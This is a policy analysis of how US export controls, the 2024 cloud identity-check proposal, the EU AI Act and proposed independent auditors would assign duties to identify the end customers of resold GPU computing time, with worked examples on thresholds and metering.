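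BIS's main requirement, according to the National Law Review article on chip imports, is that a seller obtain information about the data center's KYC checks and be able to hand it over. Those checks must establish whether anyone from Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data center's customers. Otherwise, a Chinese company could set up or spin off a subsidiary in Singapore and rent in its name.

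If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the problem before the sale.

This puts pressure on a resale chain even when its two ends have no contract with each other. Suppose the host wants 1,000 more GPUs and the reseller won't identify its customers. The host can't answer the chip seller's questions, so the seller would be taking a serious legal risk by shipping. The host then has a strong reason to make the reseller identify its customers, or to replace it. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider risked penalties if it didn't act against a bad reseller. Here, the host may also lose its supply of chips.

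But if a host's "customers" are only the resellers that sign its contracts, it could stop after checking that they have no Chinese owners. It would then miss a Chinese developer renting from one of them, even though that developer's indirect access counts toward the threshold. A careful host would also ask who the resellers' customers are. The resellers may object for the same reasons as before, including the fear that the host will take their business.

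A seller can also do everything BIS asks and still receive false answers. These checks don't require an outside auditor, so the seller depends on the host's answers, and the host on the reseller's. The presumption of knowledge is useful against a host that gives no answer, but much less so when the host passes on a false name in good faith.

### After the sale

A host may keep its GPUs for years, and its customers will change in that time. Under the rule, the seller's knowledge matters at the time of sale, so much of the later responsibility falls on whoever holds the chips.

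Responsibility follows the chips through the legal concept of a "transfer (in-country)", a change that happens within a foreign country after the original export. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, which can require a license. A Japanese host with 5,000 H100s needs permission to start renting 800 of them to a Chinese developer, even though the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Data centers that American companies operate abroad are not exempt.

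Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that when a sale does not need a license, the seller must tell the recipient that renting more than 12 million TPP to covered companies would need one, and that the recipient would have to apply for it. The seller must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

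Data centers already supplying covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue. BIS says it will consider applications under section 744.24 case by case.

It is uncertain whether the license requirement covers resellers. A host clearly possesses the GPUs, but a reseller may never possess any hardware, since it has only bought temporary use of it. A reseller might still be "responsible for" the GPUs, particularly if it controls the software on them, and Jones Day describes the 90-day requirement as applying to entities that provide remote access, which a reseller does. If the license requirement does not cover resellers, the company that knows the most about the end customer has no duty under it, and the host has to get the information by contract.

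Jones Day and Katten both report that the rule also covers customers that train or supply models for covered companies, even if those companies don't use the GPUs themselves. Suppose a Canadian developer with no Chinese owners rents 800 H100s through the reseller to train a model for a client in Beijing, and the client never logs in to the machines. The host would need to know about the contract between its reseller's customer and that client, which billing records and network traffic are unlikely to show.

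An exemption creates a similar difficulty. A data center needs no license if it supplies computing only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content and generates nothing new. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Chinese online retailers are likely to be interested, but a host that does not look at its customers' code has to rely on what they say they are running. A customer could use the same GPUs to recommend shoes during the day and train a language model at night. The host might notice the change in network traffic, at least for a large training run.

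### The 50 percent test

BIS also reads an older rule as covering some rentals. In October 2023 it restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, a provision now in section 744.23 of the export regulations. BIS says a chip is for such a company if the company buys it or is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center. A primary user has more than 50% of the data center's total computing.

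This test measures a customer's share of a data center's computing power, so it covers different customers than the 12 million TPP threshold does. A Chinese company renting 512 of a data center's 1,000 H100s has 51% of the computing power and about 8.1 million TPP, so it meets the 50 percent test but stays below the new threshold. A Chinese company renting 800 of 10,000 H100s has 8% of the computing power and about 12.7 million TPP, so only the new threshold applies.

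Resale can also hide how much of a data center one customer uses. A Chinese company might rent 30% of one through each of two resellers. It would have 60% in total, but each reseller would see only 30%. The host can calculate the shares but needs to know which company is behind each one.

According to WilmerHale, BIS says that companies that violated the older requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". That would be uncomfortable for companies that thought such rentals were legal, as many had reason to think.

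### Does BIS have the authority?

Companies had relied on BIS's own advice. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations do not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It reasoned that a company renting out computing does not send the user any goods, software or technology, and it reaffirmed its conclusion in 2014.

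BIS can try to reconcile the two positions, since the 2009 opinion concerned the service of supplying computing and the 2023 rule concerned shipments of chips. It could hold that renting out a computer is not an export, but that shipping a chip to Malaysia for a Chinese renter is an export for a Chinese company. The words "for an entity" are broad enough to allow this, and BIS's May 2025 warning about large data centers suggests that it was already concerned about who was behind some purchases.

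Still, the 2023 rule did not explicitly cover rentals. The National Law Review article mocks the idea that the prohibition had been there all along, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the older rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. Moolenaar's praise for closing a loophole also fits badly with the claim, since a loophole is something the law had left open. BIS may persuade a court that its reading is possible, but it will have more trouble showing that companies should have known about it in 2023.

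BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it express power to restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through the cloud. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. If the current Congress ends in January 2027 without enacting it, supporters will have to start again. WilmerHale points out that BIS apparently supported the bill on the premise that it needed a change in the statute. This doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have, but an opponent in court would bring it up.

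BIS calls the November rule a logical extension of its existing controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That claim is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and transfers of controlled items. A condition on a new sale fits that authority well, because there is a shipment to regulate and BIS already refuses exports for military uses. The duty on a host that changes its customers is harder to justify, because it depends on treating a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware. The 90-day requirement is the most doubtful, because it covers chips that are already installed and services that are already running. WilmerHale also observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the new license would lift.

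If a court accepted only the first part, sellers would still have to ask hosts about their customers, and hosts would still have to answer to get new chips. But a host that had finished buying chips could take on Chinese customers with much less to fear.

The same legal basis explains why the text does not cover data centers inside the United States. Installing a chip in Virginia is not an export, and the export regulations define a transfer (in-country) as one within a foreign country. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 758 H100s from a host in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, while a host in Japan would need a license to rent it the same chips. The 2024 proposal would at least have made the Virginia host check who the developer was.

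## The case for leaving the duties with the reseller and the customer

The export rules and the 2024 proposal put questions about the end customer to companies further up the chain, which have no contract with that customer. The alternative is to leave the duties with the reseller, which the customer signs with and pays. The reseller measures each customer's usage, sends the bill, checks who the customer is and answers for failures. If the host needs information about the people using its machines, it asks the reseller and may rely on the answer.

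The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) gives the fullest defense of this view. It is a trade group of cloud companies, data centers, web hosts and domain-name businesses, most of them small or medium-sized. In April 2024 it asked the Department of Commerce to withdraw the proposed rule on cloud customers. In its filing, the group mostly objects to the rule as a whole, but several of its arguments apply directly to resale.

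### What a host can know, and at what cost

The proposal gave hosts and US resellers the same duty to collect customers' contact and payment details. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said the two "occupy very different positions in the value chain". A host may have no reason to hold payment details for a reseller's customer. The coalition wanted Commerce to divide the duties more finely along the chain, but it did not propose a specific division.

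It did say who should not count as a reseller. A company that rents servers to build an application, and whose users cannot install their own software, would be an ordinary customer. If one of the three end customers in the 512-GPU chain runs a public chatbot on its GPUs, it would not have to identify the chatbot's users. Without some limit of this kind, the chain would never end.

Cost is the coalition's main concern for small firms. Commerce had estimated that checking one customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells software for such checks, in which a single review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering and more than $1 million to set up an identity program, because its sign-up system collects only what it needs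 for payment and cannot verify documents.

These figures suit a web host with thousands of automatic sign-ups better than a GPU reseller. The reseller in the example has three customers and can check them by hand, which would cost $13,500 even at the top of the survey's range. Time is a bigger problem because the fastest review in the survey takes longer than the 30-day rental. A customer that needs GPUs this month will go to a supplier that does fewer checks.

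A customer's ownership is harder to check than its identity. The coalition said that cloud companies rarely, if ever, ask who owns a customer, that private companies treat the information as sensitive, and that public records for listed companies show only direct shareholders. Under the November 2026 chip rule, a small reseller may now have to collect this information, which the coalition expected to be "exceedingly difficult" to get.

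The coalition argues that some people have ordinary reasons not to hand over their names and addresses, and that people living under repressive governments may depend on anonymity. This is a strong objection to checking everyone who rents a small server, but a much weaker one to checking a company that rents 256 H100s, which has to sign a contract anyway. In a resale chain, though, privacy is also a reason to keep the documents in one place. If the reseller has already checked a customer's passports and ownership papers, sending copies to the host gives thieves a second place to steal them from.

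The coalition also said that cloud companies cannot monitor customers' workloads and lack the staff to judge whether a program meets a technical definition of dangerous AI. Elsewhere in the filing, it praised the same companies for catching abuse by comparing account activity with past behavior. Both claims can be true if a host can notice unusual activity without knowing what the software does. A host might spot a very large training run that way, but it could not tell whether the resulting model would help an attacker, which was part of what the 2024 proposal would have required to be reported. The argument is weaker against reports on the amount of computing, as is ITIF's similar point about banks.

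### Relying on the customer's word

If Commerce went ahead anyway, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted suppliers to be able to rely on what customers told them. It cited a US rule on television captions as precedent. Under that rule, a distributor may rely on a program maker's certificate about captioning, and is not responsible for a false one unless it knew or should have known it was false.

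The coalition would have exempted cheap services for individuals and small businesses entirely. For larger customers, it proposed the following, as long as the supplier kept the right to suspend anyone it had reason to think was breaking the law or its own terms of use:

| Customer | What the supplier would need |
|---|---|
| Apparently American | A US internet address at sign-up, a US billing address or the customer's own certificate. No ownership check |
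| Foreign individual | The person's own statement, unless the supplier has specific reasons to doubt it |
| Foreign company | At least two good-faith requests for ownership information around sign-up, then yearly requests |
| Any customer training AI | The customer's certificate on whether its model meets the government's criteria |

These conditions would protect honest suppliers from penalties, but they would stop few people who wanted to hide. A foreign developer could pass as American by signing up through a server in Ohio. A foreign company could ignore two emails, and the supplier would have met its duty without learning anything.

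The caption rule is also an awkward model because viewers can see that captions are missing and complain, while few people outside the customer's company would notice a false certificate about AI training. The coalition's proposal on AI certificates leaves out the exception for suppliers that should have known a certificate was false. Including it would bring the proposal closer to the knowledge standard in the 2026 export rule.

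Another of the coalition's requests fits poorly with its own argument. The coalition wanted the 2024 proposal's exemption for suppliers with good measures against abuse to cover all of their resellers too. A reseller could then skip identity checks because its host was good at detecting fraud, even though the host did not know the reseller's customers.

### How existing contracts divide the work

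Large clouds have sold through resellers for years, and their contracts show how much they leave to those resellers. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, publishes a guide for customers who buy through a distributor or through a seller that the distributor supplies. Microsoft's partner agreement includes terms for indirect resellers, which buy from a distributor that Microsoft has authorized. Google's partner agreement sets general terms for reselling its cloud products, though the New Zealand version has a schedule for Workspace, its office software, but not for GPUs. NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* cover its own marketplace.

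| Question | AWS | Microsoft | Google | NVIDIA marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the end customer? | The customer, on its own AWS account | The customer, or a partner on its behalf | The reseller, which gives Google contact details | Buyer and host, after the host accepts a request |
| Who sees usage? | AWS and the distributor | Partners can read activity logs | Google may monitor it | NVIDIA learns only the capacity, start date and length of a contract |
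| Who sets the price? | The seller or distributor | The reseller, with a cap on some discounted government sales | The reseller | Buyer and host |
| Who gives support? | The seller or distributor is the contact for what it sells | The reseller | The reseller first, then Google | The host, if the contract provides for it |
| What must the customer accept from the cloud? | An agreement with AWS | An agreement with Microsoft | Google's terms, where the product requires them | NVIDIA's terms for using the site |

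All three clouds leave prices, bills and first-line support to their resellers. Google goes furthest on payment, because a reseller owes the fees for its customers' usage even if the customers never pay. Revolgy's *Google Cloud Platform Specific Terms* pass this arrangement on to the reseller's customers, who must pay according to Revolgy's own measurements and may not bring claims against Google. This closely fits the coalition's view, but it also lets the reseller earn more by counting more hours, unless the customer has billing data to check the count against.

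The clouds rely less on the reseller to identify the customer. In the standard AWS arrangement, the account carries the customer's legal name and email domain, while the billing and tax details belong to the distributor. AWS therefore knows whose account it is and can meter it separately. Under the "consolidated billing" setting, AWS shows the distributor only usage and invoices. Under "all features", the distributor controls what the customer's accounts can do and may be able to read the customer's content. Nobody can switch back from "all features" to "consolidated billing".

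Microsoft relies more on its partners' word, but it keeps a record. According to Microsoft's instructions, a purchase can go through only after the customer accepts Microsoft's agreement directly or a partner attests that the customer has accepted it. The partner gives the name and contact details of the person who accepted, and Microsoft emails that person within 30 minutes. Small indirect resellers cannot attest in Microsoft's system and have to go through their distributor. In October 2025, Microsoft began blocking new purchases for customers whose attestations dated from before April 2023, until someone renewed the attestations.

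The email check takes little effort, and most suppliers could copy it. It would catch a reseller that signed up a real company without asking, but a reseller that invented a customer could get past it by supplying an address that it controls.

Google's contract addresses the fear that a supplier will steal its reseller's customers. Google gets contact details for every customer but may use them only for purposes such as setting up products, filling unusual orders and running satisfaction surveys. It also promises not to use the reseller's confidential information to solicit those customers. But Google may still approach customers it already deals with or can find without that information, and a reseller would struggle to prove which information Google had used. Even so, a host in a GPU chain that wants customers' names could offer the same terms.

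Under the same agreement, if an authority demands one side's confidential information from the other, the side that receives the demand must first try to send the authority to the information's owner. A government that asked Google about a reseller's customers might therefore end up asking the reseller.

Contracts can also shorten the resale chain. Google lets a reseller sell to another reseller only if Google has authorized that reseller and lists it in its directory. Microsoft's indirect resellers may sell only to customers that buy for their own use. Under an undated set of AWS license terms for resellers' customers, the customer is responsible for its own users, must give them consistent terms and must cut off any user it learns is breaking them.

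None of this helps much when a reseller buys in bulk. According to the AWS guide, some distributors resell from their own AWS accounts. The guide does not apply to those sales, and customers get their information from the distributor or seller. The 512-GPU chain works in much the same way.

The NVIDIA marketplace hides names so that buyers and hosts choose each other on technical grounds. A host does not learn who wants its GPUs until it accepts the request. Accepting does not create a contract, so the host can still check the buyer and decline the deal. NVIDIA accepts no responsibility for how either side behaves.

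### Developers that report their own computing

Customers can also report directly to the authority, so the host and reseller have nothing to pass on. The EU's AI Act requires this of developers of the largest AI models. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Act's preamble notes that developers can usually tell in advance because they have to reserve computing capacity before training.

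At the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assume, about 3,800 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The reseller's 512 GPUs would need about 22 months.

The Act counts the cumulative computing used to build a model, whether the developer owns the machines, rents them from one host or spreads the work over five resellers. The Commission's guidelines include computing that adds to the model's abilities, such as initial training, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and exclude work that doesn't, such as testing.

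Suppose a developer trains a model on 3,000 H100s from a host for 90 days and generates training data on another 1,000 from a reseller over the same period. At 34% utilization, training uses 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and data generation uses 2.6 × 10²⁴. Together they just exceed the threshold, but neither supplier could tell from its own records.

The developer has to supply the figure. Calculating it from the hardware requires the chip types and hours from each supplier's invoices, but a reseller's invoice may not give much detail. The developer can instead calculate the figure from parameters and training tokens, which requires nothing from the suppliers.

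Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company cannot find out how much computing the original used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead.

This system suits resale well. The reseller keeps its customer list, the host is not involved, and the company that knows the most about the training run reports it. But that company also has a reason to report a figure below the threshold, because a developer above it must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. With the Commission's 30% margin, a developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 9.3 × 10²⁴. The margin is for genuine uncertainty, and the guidelines ask for a best estimate, but it would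 be hard to prove that a developer had picked a low figure on purpose.

The Commission can demand documents from the developer and fine it for false information. That power does not extend to the host or the reseller, whose records would be the obvious ones to compare with the developer's. The duty to notify also applies only to models that a developer places on the EU market, so a Chinese company that trains on rented GPUs in Malaysia and releases its model only at home does not have to notify the Commission.

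Self-reporting would not work for export controls either. The November rule applies to 758 or more H100s, and 758 would take about 15 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 34% utilization. A company trying to get around the controls also has no reason to report itself.

### The reseller's interest in keeping quiet

The reseller knows its customers best. It negotiated the contracts, receives the payments and handles the first complaint when something breaks. Microsoft tells partners in its reseller program that they own the customer relationship "end to end".

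The reseller also loses the most by reporting a customer. The customer with 256 GPUs accounts for half of the reseller's GPU-hours. If the reseller reports that customer and has to cut it off, the reseller loses that income and may still owe the host for the whole month, whereas it loses nothing by staying silent unless someone finds out.

Supporters of leaving the duties with the reseller can reply that liability, certification and the threat of losing supply also give resellers reasons to report. The evidence for liability comes mainly from banking, where reports of large transactions were rare until regulators began to impose penalties. That supports a legal duty enforced by a regulator, but it is unclear whether the November rule puts such a duty on resellers. Contracts also create some liability. Microsoft's indirect resellers must defend Microsoft against claims arising from their sales,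 and Google has a similar but narrower clause. But a small reseller can pay only as much as it has, and these clauses protect the cloud company without helping to find the hidden customer.

Certification screens out the weakest resellers. AWS says that joining its partner network does not by itself give a company the right to resell. Microsoft's *Cloud Solution Provider authorization requirements*, which Microsoft began enforcing in October 2025, are stricter for partners that buy directly from it. Such a partner must have spent at least 12 months as an indirect reseller, have at least $1 million in yearly revenue from the program, and pass a business check and an automated assessment of its billing, compliance, support and security. Meeting these requirements shows that a company can do the job, but not that it is telling the truth about a particular customer. The revenue requirement also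 shuts out the small firms that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wants to protect.

The strongest threat to a reseller is losing its supplier, because it would then have nothing to sell. Google can immediately stop serving a customer that engages in illegal or deceptive practices, and can also end the reseller's contract. Microsoft can end an indirect reseller's authorization on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. These contract terms give the cloud providers the power to cut off resellers, but are not evidence that the providers use it against resellers that misidentify their customers.

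There is some reason to doubt that Google and Microsoft would catch and cut off a reseller that gives false customer names. Google's right to monitor usage exists so that it can verify that the reseller paid the correct regional price. Microsoft's audits can cover all of a reseller's duties, but they normally happen no more than once a year and with 30 days' warning, and the reseller pays for the audit only if it finds a material breach or a large enough unpaid amount. Both companies are well equipped to catch a reseller that underpays. If a reseller reports a false customer name but pays in full, they lose no money, and cutting it off would lose them a good account.

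The November rule may change this for hosts that still need chips, but it is too soon to know whether they will drop profitable resellers because of it.

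## The case for independent auditors

A reseller has little reason to report its largest customer, and a host has little reason to report its largest reseller. One solution is for an outside auditor to check both companies' records. Avellar and Grunewald have the most detailed plan for this, first published in August 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where Grunewald works.

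Their starting point is that BIS cannot do the checking alone. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 checks a year on buyers of controlled goods, according to Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a summary of a paper written with Onni Aarne. Avellar and Grunewald therefore look for checks that private companies could carry out and that BIS could introduce within about a year. Six of their ten checks are about where the chips are. The other four are about who uses them and for what:

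| Check | What happens | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC checks | The exporter or an auditor researches a high-risk buyer's owners and business | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| KYC compliance audits | An auditor reviews whether the exporter did its checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business checks | An auditor compares a customer's declared use with public records | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
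| Compute provisioning audits | The cloud provider totals each customer's computing and submits its records | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The researchers rated the checks by their own judgment and did not test them. "Medium" means a check gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. "Novel" means nobody uses the check for export controls yet. "Relatively invasive" looks too mild for the provisioning audit. The researchers' top category, "invasive", covers access to sensitive information about a company's operations, which seems to include a list of a cloud provider's largest customers and how much compute each one used.

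### The compute provisioning audit

The audit has four steps. First, the provider collects its billing records, the cluster allocation logs that show which machines each customer held, and any utilization or power readings it has. Second, it calculates each customer's FLOP from peak speed, utilization and time. Third, it adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against the GPU-hours it billed. Fourth, it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

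Avellar and Grunewald assign all four steps to the cloud provider, so their audit is closer to self-reporting than to an independent audit. Independent review would begin when someone examined the provider's submission, but they don't describe how to do that. Their instructions for on-site inspections are much more detailed and even cover checking serial-number stickers for tampering.

The third step can also be a weak check. A provider that cannot measure utilization may estimate FLOP by applying a default percentage to billed hours. Checking that estimate against billed hours does not verify it, because it was calculated from those hours. The step is useful only if the allocation logs or utilization readings come from a different system than the bills, and even then the same company controls both.

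An auditor could do better by starting with the GPU-hours the machines could supply. A host with 2,000 H100s has 1,440,000 GPU-hours to sell in 30 days. If its report accounts for 1,200,000, the auditor should ask about the other 240,000, which would be more than enough to hide the customer with 256 GPUs. The machines may have been idle or under repair, and power records would help show whether they were. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this check that relies on sensors outside the chips instead of the provider's records.

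Auditors can be fooled in person too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already sent to China, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Editing a log is much easier than building a dummy server. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their checks rely partly on documents a company could falsify. They argue that each check still makes evasion harder and more expensive, and that the effect accumulates when BIS combines several.

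Customers' statements about themselves have the same problem. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export compliance audits, points out that an end-use certificate is only the buyer's own statement and needs outside evidence to support it. In a resale chain, the customer's statement may reach the auditor through the reseller and then the host, neither of which gains anything by questioning it.

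### A limit on FLOP or on capacity

When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, BIS did not directly regulate cloud access. They designed the provisioning audit for a possible future rule, such as a cap on the FLOP that a foreign provider could supply to certain customers. The November 2026 rule set its limit in TPP instead, so half-yearly FLOP totals are a poor way to check compliance.

A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one week is over the limit, while one that rents 256 for 30 days is far under it, even though the second company's half-yearly total would be higher at equal utilization. An auditor checking the November rule would need each day's allocation logs but not utilization data. The arithmetic would be easier, but the auditor would still have the harder job of finding out who the customers are.

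### Deciding whom to examine

To limit the intrusion, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only customers in places with a high risk of prohibited uses, and only if they use more than a certain number of GPU-hours in a quarter. They don't specify the number.

If BIS set the threshold at 150,000 GPU-hours per quarter, the customer with 256 GPUs would exceed it if its 30-day rental fell within one quarter. If the rental ran from mid-March to mid-April, the customer would use about 92,000 GPU-hours in each quarter, and nobody would examine it. The reseller's other two customers would also use about 92,000 each if they split the remaining GPUs evenly. A threshold in GPU-hours is also looser for newer chips. By TPP, an Nvidia B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a customer with B200s could do more than twice as much computing before reaching the threshold. A rolling 90-day total weighted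 by chip speed would fix both problems, and a provider could calculate it from its billing data.

A threshold also gives a provider a reason to undercount. The researchers recognize this in their KYC audits, where an exporter could avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a buyer had crossed the threshold.

### Auditing the KYC checks

A KYC compliance audit examines whether an exporter checked its customers properly. An accredited auditor, or an accredited company that uses software to search ownership records, would write a report on each buyer above a threshold. The report would cover the buyer's owners and affiliations, where and for what purpose it will use the chips, whether it appears on US restricted lists, and how the exporter handled any warning signs. The exporter would upload the report to a BIS platform. Software would compare the reports with export licenses and shipment records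 to find buyers with no report, and BIS staff would review the high-risk cases.

The comparison with shipment records is the strongest part, because a shipment with no matching report reveals a missing buyer. Renting out GPUs creates no shipment, so the closest substitute is the host's allocation log, which in a resale chain shows only the reseller.

The audit might still cover hosts. Avellar and Grunewald count a company that makes an in-country transfer as an "exporter," and under the November rule a host makes such a transfer when it starts renting its chips for a prohibited use. An auditor could then review the host's checks on its customers. A reseller with no hardware probably would not count as an exporter.

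### Who pays the auditor

BIS has no accreditation system for export auditors. Grunewald proposes one in which importers of certain goods would have to hire an accredited, for-profit auditor. BIS could make this a condition of a license, or let an importer skip the license if it hired an approved auditor. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS, manufacturers and new specialist firms could apply for accreditation. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize an auditor that did not carry it out.

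Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 a chip, and BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the program.

Those estimates are for finding missing chips. They work out to about $3,000 per inspection and assume that auditors visit larger sites more often than small ones. Checking customers is a separate job, because a site's GPUs may stay in place for years while its customers change every month, and each new customer needs its own ownership check. The bank reviews that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited cost between $500 and $4,500 each. That is affordable for large GPU customers, but the total cost depends on the number of customers, and the $2.50 figure doesn't include these checks.

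The importer would choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to find problems. BIS's approval of the audit plan limits this, but the penalty Grunewald describes is for failing to follow the plan, so an auditor that followed a weak plan and missed a hidden customer might face no penalty. Competition could push plans toward the cheapest one that BIS would accept. Assigning auditors to importers at random, or having BIS collect the fees and pay the auditors, would reduce the auditor's financial dependence on the importer but would be somewhat less efficient. By contrast, the laboratories that test chips bound for China under the January 2026 rule may have no financial stake in the sale.

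### Approved data centers

BIS has asked data centers for similar reports before. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) let it approve foreign data centers as "validated end users", which could receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, an approved data center had to report every January and July on:

- its current inventory of controlled chips and equipment
- when the items arrived and who received them
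- how it was using its computing power
- its current customers, with a description of each one's utilization

It also had to let US officials review its records on site. BIS could set further conditions, such as a cap on the computing supplied to companies or countries of concern.

This is close to what Avellar and Grunewald want, except that government officials did the reviewing. BIS expected the rule to bring only about ten applications, which its own staff could handle. A program covering every foreign data center with a few hundred GPUs would be much larger, which is the main argument for private auditors.

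The rule asked for "current customers" without mentioning a reseller's customers, so a host that rented 512 GPUs to one reseller could have listed a single customer. BIS recognized that data centers involve several companies, and it split the program in two in January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may use them. The two new programs differed in who could apply and where they could build, but the split did not settle who should report a reseller's customers. The November 2026 rule abolished the data center program, according to Holland & Knight, and the reporting duty ended with it.

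A private version may come from the United Arab Emirates. In February 2026 G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, announced plans to build an "assurance framework" for the American chips in its data centers. According to The National (2026), G42 already had approval to buy powerful Nvidia chips. It plans to verify where the chips are and who controls them, track their use cryptographically, and set up channels to regulators. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that their end-use checks could support the project. But the announcement names no outside auditor, so for now G42 would be vouching for its own chips.

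### Customers with several suppliers

A customer can spread its work over several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald think provisioning audits would probably need a platform where providers share usage data, similar to the systems banks use to spot fraud across institutions. They do not say who would run it. Egan and Heim's antitrust concern would be smaller if BIS or an auditor held the data and providers could not see one another's customers.

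The platform would be less useful for checking the November rule, because the rule lets a customer split its GPUs between unlinked sites. Shared data could still help show that two sites are linked, or that one company is renting GPUs in the same building through two resellers.

Resale would also complicate the totals. In the 512-GPU chain, the host would report 368,640 GPU-hours for the reseller, and the reseller would report the same hours again for its three customers. If the platform added the two reports, it would count 737,280 GPU-hours. If only hosts reported, the total would be correct but the three customers would be missing from the data. The platform would need to mark wholesale hours and replace them with the reseller's figures. It would also need one identifier for each customer, so that a company renting from both a host and a reseller is counted once.

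### Reaching the reseller's customers

Avellar and Grunewald discuss the resale of chips but not of computing time. Nvidia's distributors usually sell through smaller resellers, and following every chip through them would involve many companies and countries. They conclude that checks on export documents should concentrate on direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries. For resold computing time, an audit of the host under their plan would produce one line for the whole chain, with the reseller's name and 368,640 GPU-hours.

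One way to go further is to treat the reseller as a cloud provider and audit it too. The reseller has the customers' names and bills, but it may not have the host's allocation logs, and BIS has less leverage over it because it bought no chips. The other way is to require the host, which does need chips, to include audit rights in its contract with the reseller through a flow-down clause.

With those rights, an auditor could compare the host's log of which GPUs were in use and when with the reseller's list of which customer had each GPU, which neither company can easily do alone. If the two matched, the auditor could check the largest customer's owners in public registries and ask the customer directly whether it had sublet any of its GPUs. The auditor would tell the host only whether the hours matched and how much capacity went to companies covered by the November rule, so the reseller would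 not have to reveal its customer list to a potential competitor.

The host would have a commercial reason to pay for an independent audit, because the auditor's report might serve as part of the KYC records that a chip seller needs from a data center under the November rule. However, BIS would have to decide what such a report must contain before a seller could safely rely on it.

Customers would still lose some confidentiality, because the auditor would hold their identity documents and usage records. If the auditor also sent FLOP totals to BIS, officials could estimate the size of the models that a developer was training. A chip manufacturer acting as auditor could learn which companies rent its competitors' chips. Some countries may prohibit the transfer of customer records to an auditor, and the 2024 program for approved data centers excused applicants from listing customers where the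 law prohibited it.

The auditor's access also depends on every contract in the chain. If one of the three customers is itself a reseller, the auditor needs the right to see that company's records as well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares reviews of computing logs to tax audits, as part of a plan to stop very large training runs worldwide. But a tax authority can legally demand records from each company in a chain, while a private auditor hired by the host has only the rights that the contracts give it. A reseller that refuses access risks, at worst, losing its supply.

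## Can the bill and the usage record be checked?

All four approaches depend on a count of GPU-hours, which may come from the host or the reseller. Comparing their counts helps an auditor only if the two companies measured separately.

### How suppliers meter GPUs

Most GPU bills are based on two timestamps the supplier records, one when it gives a customer a machine and one when it takes the machine back. AWS charges for each second that a machine is in the "running" state, with a minimum of 60 seconds, according to its *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. The GPU cloud Lambda bills by the minute from when a machine passes its health checks until the customer terminates it, even if it is idle, according to its *Billing*.

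Metering the work itself would take far more data. The software in Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* takes readings from each GPU every 10 seconds by default. For the customer with 256 GPUs, that would be about 66 million readings of each metric in a 30-day month. The bill needs only one start time and one stop time per machine. The customer can also check those times fairly easily, because it knows how many machines it had and when.

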